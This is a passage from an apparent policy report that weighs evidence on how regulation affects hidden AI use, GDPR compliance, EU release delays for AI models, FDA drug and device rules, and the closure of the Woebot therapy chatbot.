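This lack of disclosure can affect readers, because articles that the detector flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as those it classed as human-written. The detector flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Russell and colleagues suggest that large papers enforce stricter editorial limits. If so, rules may reduce AI use, although large papers also have more reporters and less need for AI.

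Rules therefore don't look like the main cause of undisclosed AI use. It is still unclear whether tightening them adds some undisclosed use, because comparisons between employers show only correlations and the before-and-after evidence is weak. Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 is a clearer change to study, but it applied to a whole country rather than a workplace. A good test would introduce the same policy at different times in similar workplaces and track AI use on personal devices as well as office computers.

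There is equally little evidence on whether supplying an approved tool reduces hidden use. Gartner's 88% shows that company tools do not stop people from using personal ones, but the figure might have been higher without them. An American children's hospital launched a secure chatbot in November 2023 so that staff could use AI with patient information. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*, the paper on the project, notes that there is little data on hospital employees' use of such tools. To find out whether the chatbot reduced hidden use, the hospital would need to know how many staff used outside chatbots before and after the launch.

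A case from peer review shows that some people break a rule even when they could have chosen a looser one. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let reviewers state a preference between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed them to use it to understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers assigned the ban only to people who had chosen it or said either policy was fine. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 of these reviewers still used AI, in 795 reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of them, who were reviewing in return for having their own work considered.

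The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The rate among reviewers who had agreed to the ban must be higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were free to use AI, and the organisers expected to catch only the most careless violations. The reviewers who broke the ban had a permitted way to use AI, though some may have forgotten which policy they were under, and Agarwal and colleagues make no judgement about their intentions. Offering the choice may still have prevented many other violations. Comparing the results with those from a similar conference that banned AI for everyone and checked reviews the same way would give some idea of how many.

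## What did European privacy law do to apps, data use and AI releases?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. Researchers have therefore had much longer to study responses to it than to any AI law. It applies to organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU, including many organisations based outside the EU. It gives people the right to see, correct, move and erase their data, and it requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using that data.

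The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. By April 2022 European authorities had imposed 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion, with a single fine against WhatsApp making up about a seventh of the total. In the choice model, the fine F can be very large, but a thousand fines in four years suggests that its probability p is very small for most organisations.

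Most of the GDPR limits what organisations may do with data, whether or not they have studied the risks. The evidence on apps, websites and AI models therefore mostly concerns the burden of the whole law. Strictly speaking, only the data protection impact assessment is an assessment requirement.

### How often and how well do organisations assess privacy risks?

An organisation must carry out one of these assessments before it processes data in a way "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. If it finds a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it must consult the data protection regulator before going ahead. The hospital with the triage tool would almost certainly need an assessment, because the tool uses the health records of thousands of patients. But the hospital itself first judges whether the risk is high, and the GDPR does not require it to publish the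 assessment, so outsiders cannot count assessments as they can count entries in the American AI inventories.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many organisations do the privacy assessments they should. In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) found 45 studies of how these assessments work in practice, only four of which were quantitative. Some earlier authors had called the assessments commonplace, while others had found that many practitioners did not know about them. The assessments also seemed rare among makers of mobile health apps, which handle very sensitive data.

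*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) offers a little more evidence on quality, from interviews in early 2025 with 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries. Organisations mostly improvised their own procedures instead of using an established method. They rarely considered trade-offs between different kinds of protection, and interviewees thought the process neglected the interests of the people whose data was at stake. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, and people who agree to an hour-long interview about impact assessments are probably more conscientious than average, so typical practice may well be worse.

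Companies can produce poor data protection risk assessments even when they act in good faith. *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023) reports that privacy professionals usually have no training in risk assessment and find it hard to estimate how likely a harm is. Companies are often unsure which team should do the work. Templates help companies show that they have complied, but are less useful for working out how to protect people.

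The EU AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to do a fundamental rights assessment in addition to the privacy assessment. Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees discussed basing the new assessment on the privacy one, which would save work, but some worried about assessment fatigue. If the privacy assessment is just a filled-in template, a rights assessment based on it will have the same faults.

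### The apps that disappeared

Official reviews contain little evidence of what firms changed because of the GDPR. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the European Commission, in its two-year review, called the law an overall success based on a survey of public awareness and counts of authorities' actions. Economists have studied firms' behaviour more directly, and their best-known result is about apps.

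For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. The store has no public catalogue, so they started with a list of apps and repeatedly searched the store for similar ones, until the only additions were newly released apps. They then checked every quarter which apps were still available and how many people had installed or rated them.

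Until the autumn of 2017, about 100,000 apps left the store each quarter. In the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect, 600,000 left. In the year around that date, 1.4 million apps disappeared, roughly 1.1 million more than usual, and the number available fell by about a third.

New apps were harder to measure because the researchers often discovered an app several quarters after its release, which made the most recent groups of apps look smaller than they were. They corrected for this by comparing only apps discovered within the same interval after release. On that basis, the number of new apps fell by 47.2% after the GDPR.

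Users probably lost very little when these apps disappeared, because together the apps accounted for only about 3.3% of use. The choice model would predict this, because developers know roughly what their existing apps earn and can drop the least valuable ones.

Janßen and colleagues found that developers are bad at predicting which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. New apps' share of all use fell by 45.3%. Developers who could predict success would have responded to a new burden by dropping the weak projects and keeping the successful ones. If the GDPR caused the fall in entry, it harmed users mainly by keeping apps from being released, a form of abstention that no inventory could record.

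### The GDPR or Google?

Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group because the GDPR affects developers worldwide. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The researchers read this as a sign of the law's global reach, but we would also expect similar rates if something other than the GDPR was removing apps everywhere.

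In *Response* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, computer scientists at Oxford, say they think Google removed most of the missing apps in a long-overdue clean-up, and that Janßen and colleagues mistook this for decisions by developers. They point out that Google had announced in 2017 that it would act against apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy, and that it was improving how it detected clones and other low-quality apps.

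Daily figures support them. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. By the end of April it had lost about half a million more. The total then held steady for a month before falling again from 19 May. Tens of thousands of developers are very unlikely to have independently chosen the same day in March. The early losses also don't fit Janßen and colleagues' own theory, in which existing apps should leave when the law takes effect and not before. Their quarterly data could not separate losses in April from losses in June.

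A clean-up by Google could also explain most of the original paper's further evidence for the GDPR's role. Of the apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps, but Google was targeting such apps too. Apps with in-app purchases, which rely less on users' data for revenue, were less likely to leave. That fits the GDPR's limits on using data, but apps that earn money from their users are probably also better maintained, and so less likely to be removed in a clean-up. The apps that left had also received fewer updates, but neglected apps would be likely to leave under either explanation. The apps that left the German store had also gone from stores outside the EU, although a developer worried only about the GDPR could have withdrawn from Europe alone.

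Kollnig and Binns' case also has weaknesses. They argue that Google removed outdated apps under a policy announced in December 2017, but the articles they cite describe a technical requirement for new and updated apps, starting in late 2018. That doesn't explain why old apps disappeared in the spring. They also date the privacy clean-up to 2018 partly because the number of apps fell that year, but the clean-up is supposed to explain that fall. Figures from Google on how many apps it removed, and why, would settle most of these questions.

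The comparison with Apple is only partly convincing. Apple's App Store lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR, much the same as before it, while Google's store lost a third. But Apple charges developers $99 a year, whereas Google charges $25 once. Apple had therefore already been removing abandoned apps, so it had fewer marginal apps for the GDPR to drive away.

The number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. This makes the finding about entry more credible than the one about exit, but the estimated effect is probably still too large. Entry began to fall on both stores after mid-2017, whereas the paper's own count of developer forum posts shows hardly any discussion of the GDPR until early 2018. Entry on Google's store then fell further, to about 60,000 apps a quarter in 2020, which a one-off rise in costs in 2018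 does not easily explain.

Janßen and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Their October 2019 survey of about 650 German developers is the most direct evidence that the GDPR had some effect. Of those surveyed, 6.5% had permanently deleted at least one app because of the law. Another 13.7% had withdrawn an app temporarily, though the body of the paper says only that one in seven had removed an app. A further 8.6% had a finished app they decided not to launch. One developer had removed several small apps "in order to minimize the risk" of an unclear legal situation.

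These figures are shares of developers, not of apps, and the survey missed many developers who had given up. Even so, it is hard to reconcile 6.5% of developers with a third of all apps. Kollnig and Binns accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, so the disagreement is about how many. The survey also shows why small developers might quit over a modest burden. Nearly 40% made apps as a hobby, and fewer than half of all respondents earned anything from their apps, so for many, V was small in money terms before the law added any burden.

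### What were the missing apps worth?

To estimate the loss to users, Janßen and colleagues modelled each person as choosing between all the available apps and installing nothing. The parameter σ measures how easily one app replaces another. If σ were 1, apps would be perfect substitutes, and losing half of them would hardly matter to users. They estimated σ at 0.36, so apps are only partial substitutes.

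They then randomly removed 47.2% of the apps on sale in mid-2017 and recalculated consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay. It fell by 32%. Surplus in this model is roughly proportional to N^(1 − σ), where N is the number of apps and 1 − σ is 0.64. Keeping 52.8% of the apps therefore leaves 0.528^0.64, or about 66%, of the surplus, a loss of about a third.

This is a long-run estimate, for a store in which all the apps date from after the fall in entry. Kollnig and Binns' observation that app downloads rose by 16% between late 2017 and late 2018 therefore doesn't contradict it. But the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions:

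| Assumption | Loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Main estimate: 47.2% of apps missing at random | 32% |
| Developers can predict success slightly | 17.5% |
| Apps are much closer substitutes (σ = 0.75) | about 13% |
| Only a third of apps missing at random | about 20% |

The second row matters at least as much as the first. The number of successful apps fell by a slightly smaller proportion than the number of all apps, and from this Janßen and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.12 between the quality developers predict and the actual quality. Even such poor foresight nearly halves the loss, because a few very popular apps provide much of the value and developers are slightly more likely to go ahead with those.

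All four figures are based on the assumption that the GDPR caused the whole fall in app entry. They also include missing clones of other apps as losses if some people would have used them. Kollnig and Binns report from their own research that many apps were near-copies of popular paid apps with advertising trackers added. Users and honest developers may be better off without these copies.

People also gained some privacy. The average number of sensitive permissions per app fell from 1.42 to 1.32, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend. Using other researchers' estimates of what a permission costs a user, Janßen and colleagues value this gain at between $1.13 and $11.25 per person a year, compared with a loss of $28.74 from the missing apps. Under the 17.5% estimate, the loss would be about $16, much closer to the upper figure for privacy. The researchers put little trust in the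 dollar value of the apps because they had no good way to estimate how users respond to prices. Permissions are also a narrow measure of privacy, since they don't cover how securely a company stores data or whether it sells that data.

### Websites, cloud storage and consent banners

Websites often use outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and other services, and many of these vendors collect personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 popular sites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, which raised a standard measure of market concentration by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

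Lawmakers presumably wanted websites to drop vendors that collect data unnecessarily. But when websites keep only the largest vendors, those few companies can collect data from more of the web, so visitors don't necessarily share less data, even though fewer companies receive it. Fixed compliance costs would favour large vendors, and website owners may also feel safer with a company that has a big legal department.

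By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, although the advertising vendors that regulators watched most closely were still affected. Websites may have overreacted in May and then found ways to use the vendors lawfully. They may also have noticed that regulators had issued no fines. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, a lack of fines leads firms to doubt that an inspector can do the job.

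The change in data storage lasted longer. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% compared with similar American firms. The researchers would expect reductions of about this size if the GDPR had made data 20% more expensive.

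Unlike the app study, this study has a comparison group, though an imperfect one. Some American firms also have to obey the GDPR, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one, while some European firms may have moved data off the cloud, which would make the true effect smaller. Storing less data is one of the GDPR's aims, so part of the 26% is probably substantive compliance. The volume of data doesn't show whether firms deleted old customer files that nobody needed or gave up useful analysis.

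Consent banners provide clearer evidence of symbolic compliance. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) collected the banners on 680 popular British websites that used one of the five most common suppliers of consent software. They checked for three basic conditions drawn from European law: visitors give consent by a clear action, rejecting everything is as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box is pre-ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

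A banner could fail the test on a single point, and courts might not agree with every detail of the test. But the design affected what people chose. In an experiment with 40 participants, removing the reject button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Sites could therefore show a record of consent even though much of it came from people who would have refused if refusing had been easy. A handful of suppliers made the banner software, so a regulator could have improved hundreds of banners by making five companies change their default settings.

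Kollnig (2021), in *Tracking in apps' privacy policies*, examined 15,145 privacy policies from mobile apps in May 2019 and found that simply opening the policy's web page sent data to third parties in 48.5% of cases. Many developers had probably put the policy on a website that already contained trackers, without thinking about it. *Before and after GDPR* compared tracking in Android apps from before and after the law, and The Irish Times reported that the Oxford researchers had found only "limited change" in third-party tracking.

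### Delays to AI models

Language models raise privacy questions because companies train them on huge amounts of text and images, some containing personal data. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines whether European rules have kept such models from the public. It covers 375 models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States, or not at all, and the UK figure was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

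The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases and judged regulation to be the main cause of 56. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, which leaves three with no main cause. The 68 appear to combine EU and UK cases, since 11% of 375 models is about 41 and 7% is about 26. A model delayed or withheld in both markets would then count twice, so fewer than 68 of the 375 models may have been affected.

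GovAI describes its judgements about causes as tentative because they come from public sources. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* is an example of coverage that left out this caution. The caution matters because a company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame them for a delay, and one that is short of chips has a reason not to disclose the shortage. A company in a dispute with a regulator, however, may prefer to give no explanation. Internal launch documents would be much better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

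Comparing the EU with the UK provides evidence beyond what companies said. The two have broadly similar data protection laws, since Britain kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and to slower guidance on how the rules apply to training and using language models. If that is right, firms under similar laws abstain more often where they expect stricter enforcement and understand their duties less well. Language support may also explain some of the gap, because a model that works only in English is ready for Britain but not for most of the EU.

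Counting delays also hides large differences between them. The web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, when the model ranked as the most capable. But European developers could build on the model from the same day as American ones, so their customers could have used it through those developers' services before they could use Anthropic's own app. Images, audio and live video seem to have met more regulatory barriers than text, perhaps because a face or a voice identifies someone more directly.

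The delays became less common over time, and no publicly released models were delayed in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies had developed experienced compliance teams and had more to gain from selling everywhere, and that regulators had clarified the rules. If the companies just became better at compliance, the burden may have moved to newcomers that have yet to hire such teams, whereas clearer rules would help newcomers as well.

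Five months is also a short period. If the four companies released 20 models in that time, and each model had an independent 11% chance of delay, there would be about a one in ten chance of no delays. The longer decline makes luck a less likely explanation, but it would take another year or two of releases to be confident that the problem has gone.

In early 2026, companies offered several of the most sensitive AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. American export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and the widely available Fable. GovAI concludes that US national security policy may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

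*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any release. The study had little chance of finding such evidence, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended. The researchers warned that enforcement could still create barriers.

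John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to weigh delays when they design AI rules. They would also need to know what companies did while Europeans waited. A company that used the time to remove personal data from its training set, or to give people a way to object, was complying in substance. If it spent those weeks waiting for a regulator to answer a letter and then released the same model, the delay held up users' access without improving their privacy.

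## What do drug and medical device rules show about delay, withdrawal and substitution?

The rules for medicines and high-risk medical devices delay access by design, because patients have to wait while the maker runs trials. Economists have argued since the early 1970s about whether the trials are worth the wait, and some of their evidence is much better than any yet available for AI.

A regulator that decides which products can go on sale can err by approving one that harms people or does nothing for them, or by rejecting one that would have helped. Suppose makers submit 100 new devices, of which 60 are useful and 40 harmful, and small trials give only a rough idea of which are which. Under a lenient standard, the regulator might approve 54 useful devices and 16 harmful ones. Under a stricter standard applied to the same trials, it might approve only 4 harmful devices, but also only 42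 useful ones. With larger trials, it might approve 54 useful devices and 4 harmful ones, but patients would wait longer for the useful ones.

The public notices harm from approved drugs much more than harm from delays in approving useful ones. People injured by an approved drug can usually work out the cause, whereas the family of someone who died while a useful drug was still in trials may never hear of the drug. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) think this makes its officials too cautious. According to a 1977 essay in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, there was no obvious way to decide whether the agency approved drugs too readily or rejected them too readily, but several people had tried.

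### Peltzman and the drug lag

The best-known attempt to measure how regulation affects the supply of new drugs is a 1973 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman. It examined the 1962 drug amendments, which required proof of effectiveness in addition to the existing proof of safety. Firms introduced an average of 42 drugs containing a new chemical compound each year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to the amendments.

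Peltzman also checked whether the amendments had the benefit of keeping out useless drugs. Doctors gradually stop prescribing a drug that doesn't work, so in that case the drugs introduced after 1962 should have kept their sales better than earlier ones. He found no sign of this. According to *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic summary in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, he concluded that the amendments had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

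By the mid-1970s critics were calling the slowdown a "drug lag". Some drugs never appeared, and others reached American patients later than patients abroad. American firms increasingly launched drugs in other countries first. They could not export a drug from the United States before the FDA had approved it, so they built factories abroad.

According to a later Cato Institute essay, developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Peltzman had attributed only a doubling to the amendments, so even on his account other factors must also have raised costs.

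The main weakness of his method is that he had no comparison group. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, became public shortly before the amendments passed and would have made companies and doctors more careful under any law. Researchers may also have already found many of the drugs that were easier to find. Economists later used Britain, which did not adopt the amendments, as a comparison. They still found that the American rules had an effect, but British research had become less productive too.

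Another objection is that Peltzman's calculation assumed doctors and patients could tell whether a drug worked. Many illnesses improve without treatment, so a useless drug can keep its reputation and sales for years. *Reason* had predicted in an earlier article that the FDA's defenders would attack Peltzman's assumption because they were unlikely to produce an equally good estimate in the agency's favour. The defenders had good grounds to attack it, since doctors' difficulty in judging drugs from experience is the usual argument for requiring trials. Economists were soon debating the paper in the journal that had published it, including in a formal comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975).

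Thalidomide is weaker evidence for the 1962 amendments than people often assume, because an FDA reviewer had kept it off the American market under the older safety rules. The fair test of the amendments is whether requiring proof of effectiveness was worth the additional delay.

The fall in the number of new drugs is well documented, but the share of it caused by the amendments is less certain. The dollar figure is even less certain because it depends on the value of drugs that nobody developed.

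### What heart stents show about the value of testing

Grennan and Town (2020) had much better data on a narrower question in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. They studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, from 2004 to 2013. Both the United States and the European Union required evidence of safety. In the United States, the FDA also required proof of effectiveness, usually from a large randomised trial. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies approved devices and usually accepted smaller, cheaper trials.

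| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on sale in an average month | 11 | 39 |
| Stents on sale at some point, 2004–2013 | 21 | 109 |
| Share with a published trial before launch | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median time in trials | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents sold in both Europe and the United States reached the United States an average of 10 months after Europe. The delay was 17 months for more advanced stents, which release a drug to prevent scarring. About 81% of the stent models on sale in Europe never reached the United States. Those models still accounted for 23% of the stents that European doctors used.

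Grennan and Town used evidence from Europe to test whether the American trials taught doctors anything. Some stents on sale there were also in trials for the FDA, and others were not. European doctors' use of the stents in American trials increased and became steadier over time, as we would expect if they were learning from the results. Neither happened with the other stents. The stents in American trials were better on average from the start, but doctors' use of the two groups varied by a similar amount at launch, so there was probably as much to learn about both.

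Doctors seem to have learned almost nothing from the ordinary use of stents in Europe, because no system there linked the stent a patient received to what happened to that patient afterwards.

Grennan and Town then modelled the market to estimate how much testing would be best. More testing makes doctors more confident in stents, so more patients receive one. In the model, 12.5% of the patients examined for narrowed arteries would get a stent if there were no testing. This rises to 24% with Europe's requirements and to 29% with another 18 months of trials. But each additional month delays the product and costs its maker about $1.6 million, and some makers give up.

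In Grennan and Town's model, the best balance was 16 or 17 months of testing beyond what Europe required. The American delay was close enough to that that they could not distinguish FDA policy from the best policy. Longer trials in Europe could have raised the total value of the market to patients, hospitals and manufacturers by about 4% to 6%. Counting what Europeans were already learning from American trials cuts that gain by more than half.

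Europe was therefore benefiting from a US requirement that it did not impose itself. If the United States had relaxed its rules to the European level, the value of the European market would have fallen by an estimated 6.4%. Patients get earlier access when companies launch first in countries with lighter rules, but some of the value of that access may come from tests that another country requires.

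This conclusion is nearly the opposite of Peltzman's, but the two studies covered different products and periods. Stents also suit testing unusually well. If doctors had been half as uncertain about new stents, the best amount of additional testing in the model would have been almost none. In a version of the model with no existing stents, the best additional testing time fell to seven or eight months, because waiting does more harm when patients have no good alternative.

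Better monitoring after launch could make some of the delay unnecessary. If doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no additional cost, then in the model no trials beyond Europe's would be needed, and the value of the market would rise by up to 18%. That assumption is optimistic, because patients in ordinary care don't receive treatments at random, which makes it harder to isolate the device's effect.

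The study does not show what would happen if basic safety tests were removed, because both markets had them. It also leaves out research that companies might never start if approval is expensive. Its figure for the cost of trials comes from an industry survey. Heart specialists follow new trials more closely than most buyers follow evidence about the products they use, and Grennan and Town warn against applying the results to other products without care.

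Earlier evidence on the same question came mostly from organisations with a stake in the answer. Boston Consulting Group found no difference in recalls between devices sold in the US and Europe. The FDA responded with a list of 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not, four of which had seriously harmed patients. Recalls are too rare to show how well a device works, and because the FDA chose the 12 cases, they can't be used to estimate how often Europe made mistakes.

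### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA places medical devices in three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and formal approval. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that the device is similar to one already on sale, and most makers of Class I devices only have to register. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average reported cost of getting a device through the FDA process was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

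The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a less strictly regulated class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared these types with similar ones that did not move and with types that moved later. The FDA moved twelve types, including soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. A larger group, including ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I.

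| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | At least doubled | Up 62%, but not clearly in the preferred comparison |
| New firms entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No clear change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

The 600% increase was from a low base. Before the change, each type attracted a new firm about once every ten years, so across all 12 types the number rose from roughly one a year to eight. The firms with the least experience of the FDA increased their applications by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. We would expect this difference from the choice model when a fixed cost falls.

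The fall in injuries after the move to Class I is more surprising. Rogers attributes it to legal liability. A company that had met the FDA's Class II requirements could use that as a defence if an injured patient sued, and it lost this defence when the FDA removed the requirements. Large companies, which had more to lose in court, improved safety more than small ones that could go bankrupt instead of paying. In 2015 the FDA relaxed the rules for another group of devices, whose makers had no such defence to lose, and the safety of those devices did not change.

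This supports the liability explanation fairly well, but the safety data come from reports sent to the FDA, and people do not report every injury. Rogers found a similar fall after adjusting for how often doctors used the devices, but could do this for only 15 types. More importantly, the FDA chose to relax its rules for devices it already considered relatively safe for their class, so the results do not show what would happen if it relaxed them for a device chosen at random.

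The effect of looser regulation on safety also depended on a device's age. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II stops making safety worse once the device has been around for about 30 years, and from Class II to Class I after about 63 years. More than 80% of current Class III types are over 30 years old. The threshold comes from a line fitted through a small number of device types, so it is only approximate, but it makes sense because by then makers and regulators know most of the ways a product can fail. Most AI devices are much younger than this, and many change faster than contact lenses.

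Rogers agrees with Grennan and Town more than it might seem. Testing before sale is most valuable when a product is new and doctors are unsure about it, and less valuable for mature products if courts or monitoring can partly replace it.

### Europe tightens its device rules

In 2017 the EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation, which requires more clinical evidence for high-risk devices before and after they go on sale. The stent study supports a change in this direction. The regulation has applied since May 2021. Devices already on the market also need new certificates if a notified body approved them under the old rules.

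The notified bodies could not keep up with applications. By October 2022, according to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, because it feared that hospitals would run short of devices. The stent model includes only the time that trials take, so it leaves out the delay from queues like this one, which produces no information about the device.

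Much of the evidence on where companies launch comes from the companies themselves. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, about half of the responding manufacturers said they had made the EU a lower priority for first approval of new devices, or planned to. If they followed through, this would reverse the pattern Grennan and Town found, in which companies launched in Europe first. But the association was campaigning to change the regulation, and manufacturers could say they planned to launch elsewhere without committing to it.

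The official figures come from a more neutral source, but they count applications and certificates, which are poor measures of what patients can get. One certificate may cover many devices, and a company that lets a certificate lapse may be dropping an obsolete product that hospitals had stopped buying, or the only catheter small enough for a newborn baby. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities before they stop supplying a device if this could seriously harm patients. Those warnings should eventually provide better evidence, especially if they record what hospitals use instead.

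In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation. One change would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews based on the device's risk. This would make it cheaper to keep an established device on sale without weakening its first assessment. It would also remove the fixed deadline for re-examining the evidence, so continued scrutiny would depend largely on how thorough the reviews are.

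### Moving across a legal boundary

A company can respond to device rules by going to another country, but doctors, hospitals and software makers can often avoid a requirement without leaving, and the law deliberately allows much of this avoidance.

**In-house devices.** Under the European regulation, a hospital can make a device, including software, for its own patients without a certificate from a notified body. The device must still meet general safety requirements. The hospital cannot make the device on an industrial scale or pass it to another organisation, and must explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. If the supplier of the triage tool described earlier withdrew it, the hospital could build a replacement under these conditions. Hospital staff would know their patients better than a supplier would, but no outside body would have to check the replacement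 before they used it.

American laboratories have a similar freedom with the tests they design and use themselves. The FDA had long maintained that it could regulate these tests as devices but mostly chose not to. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in its usual requirements over four years, because it believed some of the tests gave patients wrong results. Laboratories argued that the cost would force them to drop tests for rare diseases. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, ruling that a laboratory test is a professional service, not a device.

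The ruling came before the main requirements took effect, so nobody found out how many tests would have improved and how many would have disappeared. Laboratories still have to meet federal standards for their staff and procedures, but they can develop a test for their own use without the FDA permission that a company needs to sell an equivalent kit to hospitals. That gives a developer a reason to run a laboratory instead of selling kits.

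Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors can prescribe it for another, which is called off-label prescribing. Grennan and Town mention cancer treatment, where doctors often combine drugs in ways that the original trials did not test. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) treats off-label prescribing as a relatively unregulated market and uses it to argue that the FDA does more harm than good. The comparison is useful, but it makes the unregulated market look better than it is, because doctors who prescribe off-label already know the drug's usual dose and side effects from trials that the FDA required for its approved use.

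Whether software is regulated as a medical device often depends on what its maker claims. American law generally excludes an app that promotes a healthy lifestyle from device regulation, but one that claims to treat an anxiety disorder may need the FDA's permission, even if the two work in much the same way. The law also excludes some software that advises doctors, if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. A maker that drops a medical claim because it has no evidence for it is being honest, but this changes only the app's label if everyone goes on using it as a treatment.

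The FDA's categories can be confusing. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, reports that the FDA has said none of its authorised AI devices is for mental health, although its list includes six that help diagnose autism. Moen writes for the website of the app Veisund.

### What happened to Woebot?

Woebot, a chatbot launched in 2017, used scripted conversations and techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy to help people with anxiety and low mood. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that the company announced in April 2025 that it would close the app on 30 June.

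Alison Darcy, the founder, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, she told Aguilar (2025) that this had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. Generative AI added another problem because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products built on large language models.

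Her second complaint is easy to check. According to Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), an FDA committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, but the agency had published no guidance in response by late September 2026. The FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices included no generative AI product for a mental health condition. Without guidance, a company willing to pay for an assessment would still have had to guess what it should contain.

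It is harder to say how far the FDA's requirements caused the closure. DiMe's *Woebot Case Study* shows that Woebot's apps had never had FDA authorisation. The main one had operated for eight years without it. In 2021 the agency gave a separate Woebot product for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which offers a faster review but is not approval. Aguilar describes the closure as Darcy's decision and does not report that the FDA ordered it. The requirements seem to have blocked the company's plan for a product it could market as a treatment, more than the app it already had.

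Competition probably mattered too. By 2025 anyone could talk to ChatGPT for free, and it was much more fluent than Woebot. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes Woebot's end to regulatory uncertainty and a wider preference for generative AI. In the choice model, V was falling while C stayed high, and either alone could have made the company quit.

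The company's next step looks more like displacement. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on a new product, and this time they planned to avoid the FDA.
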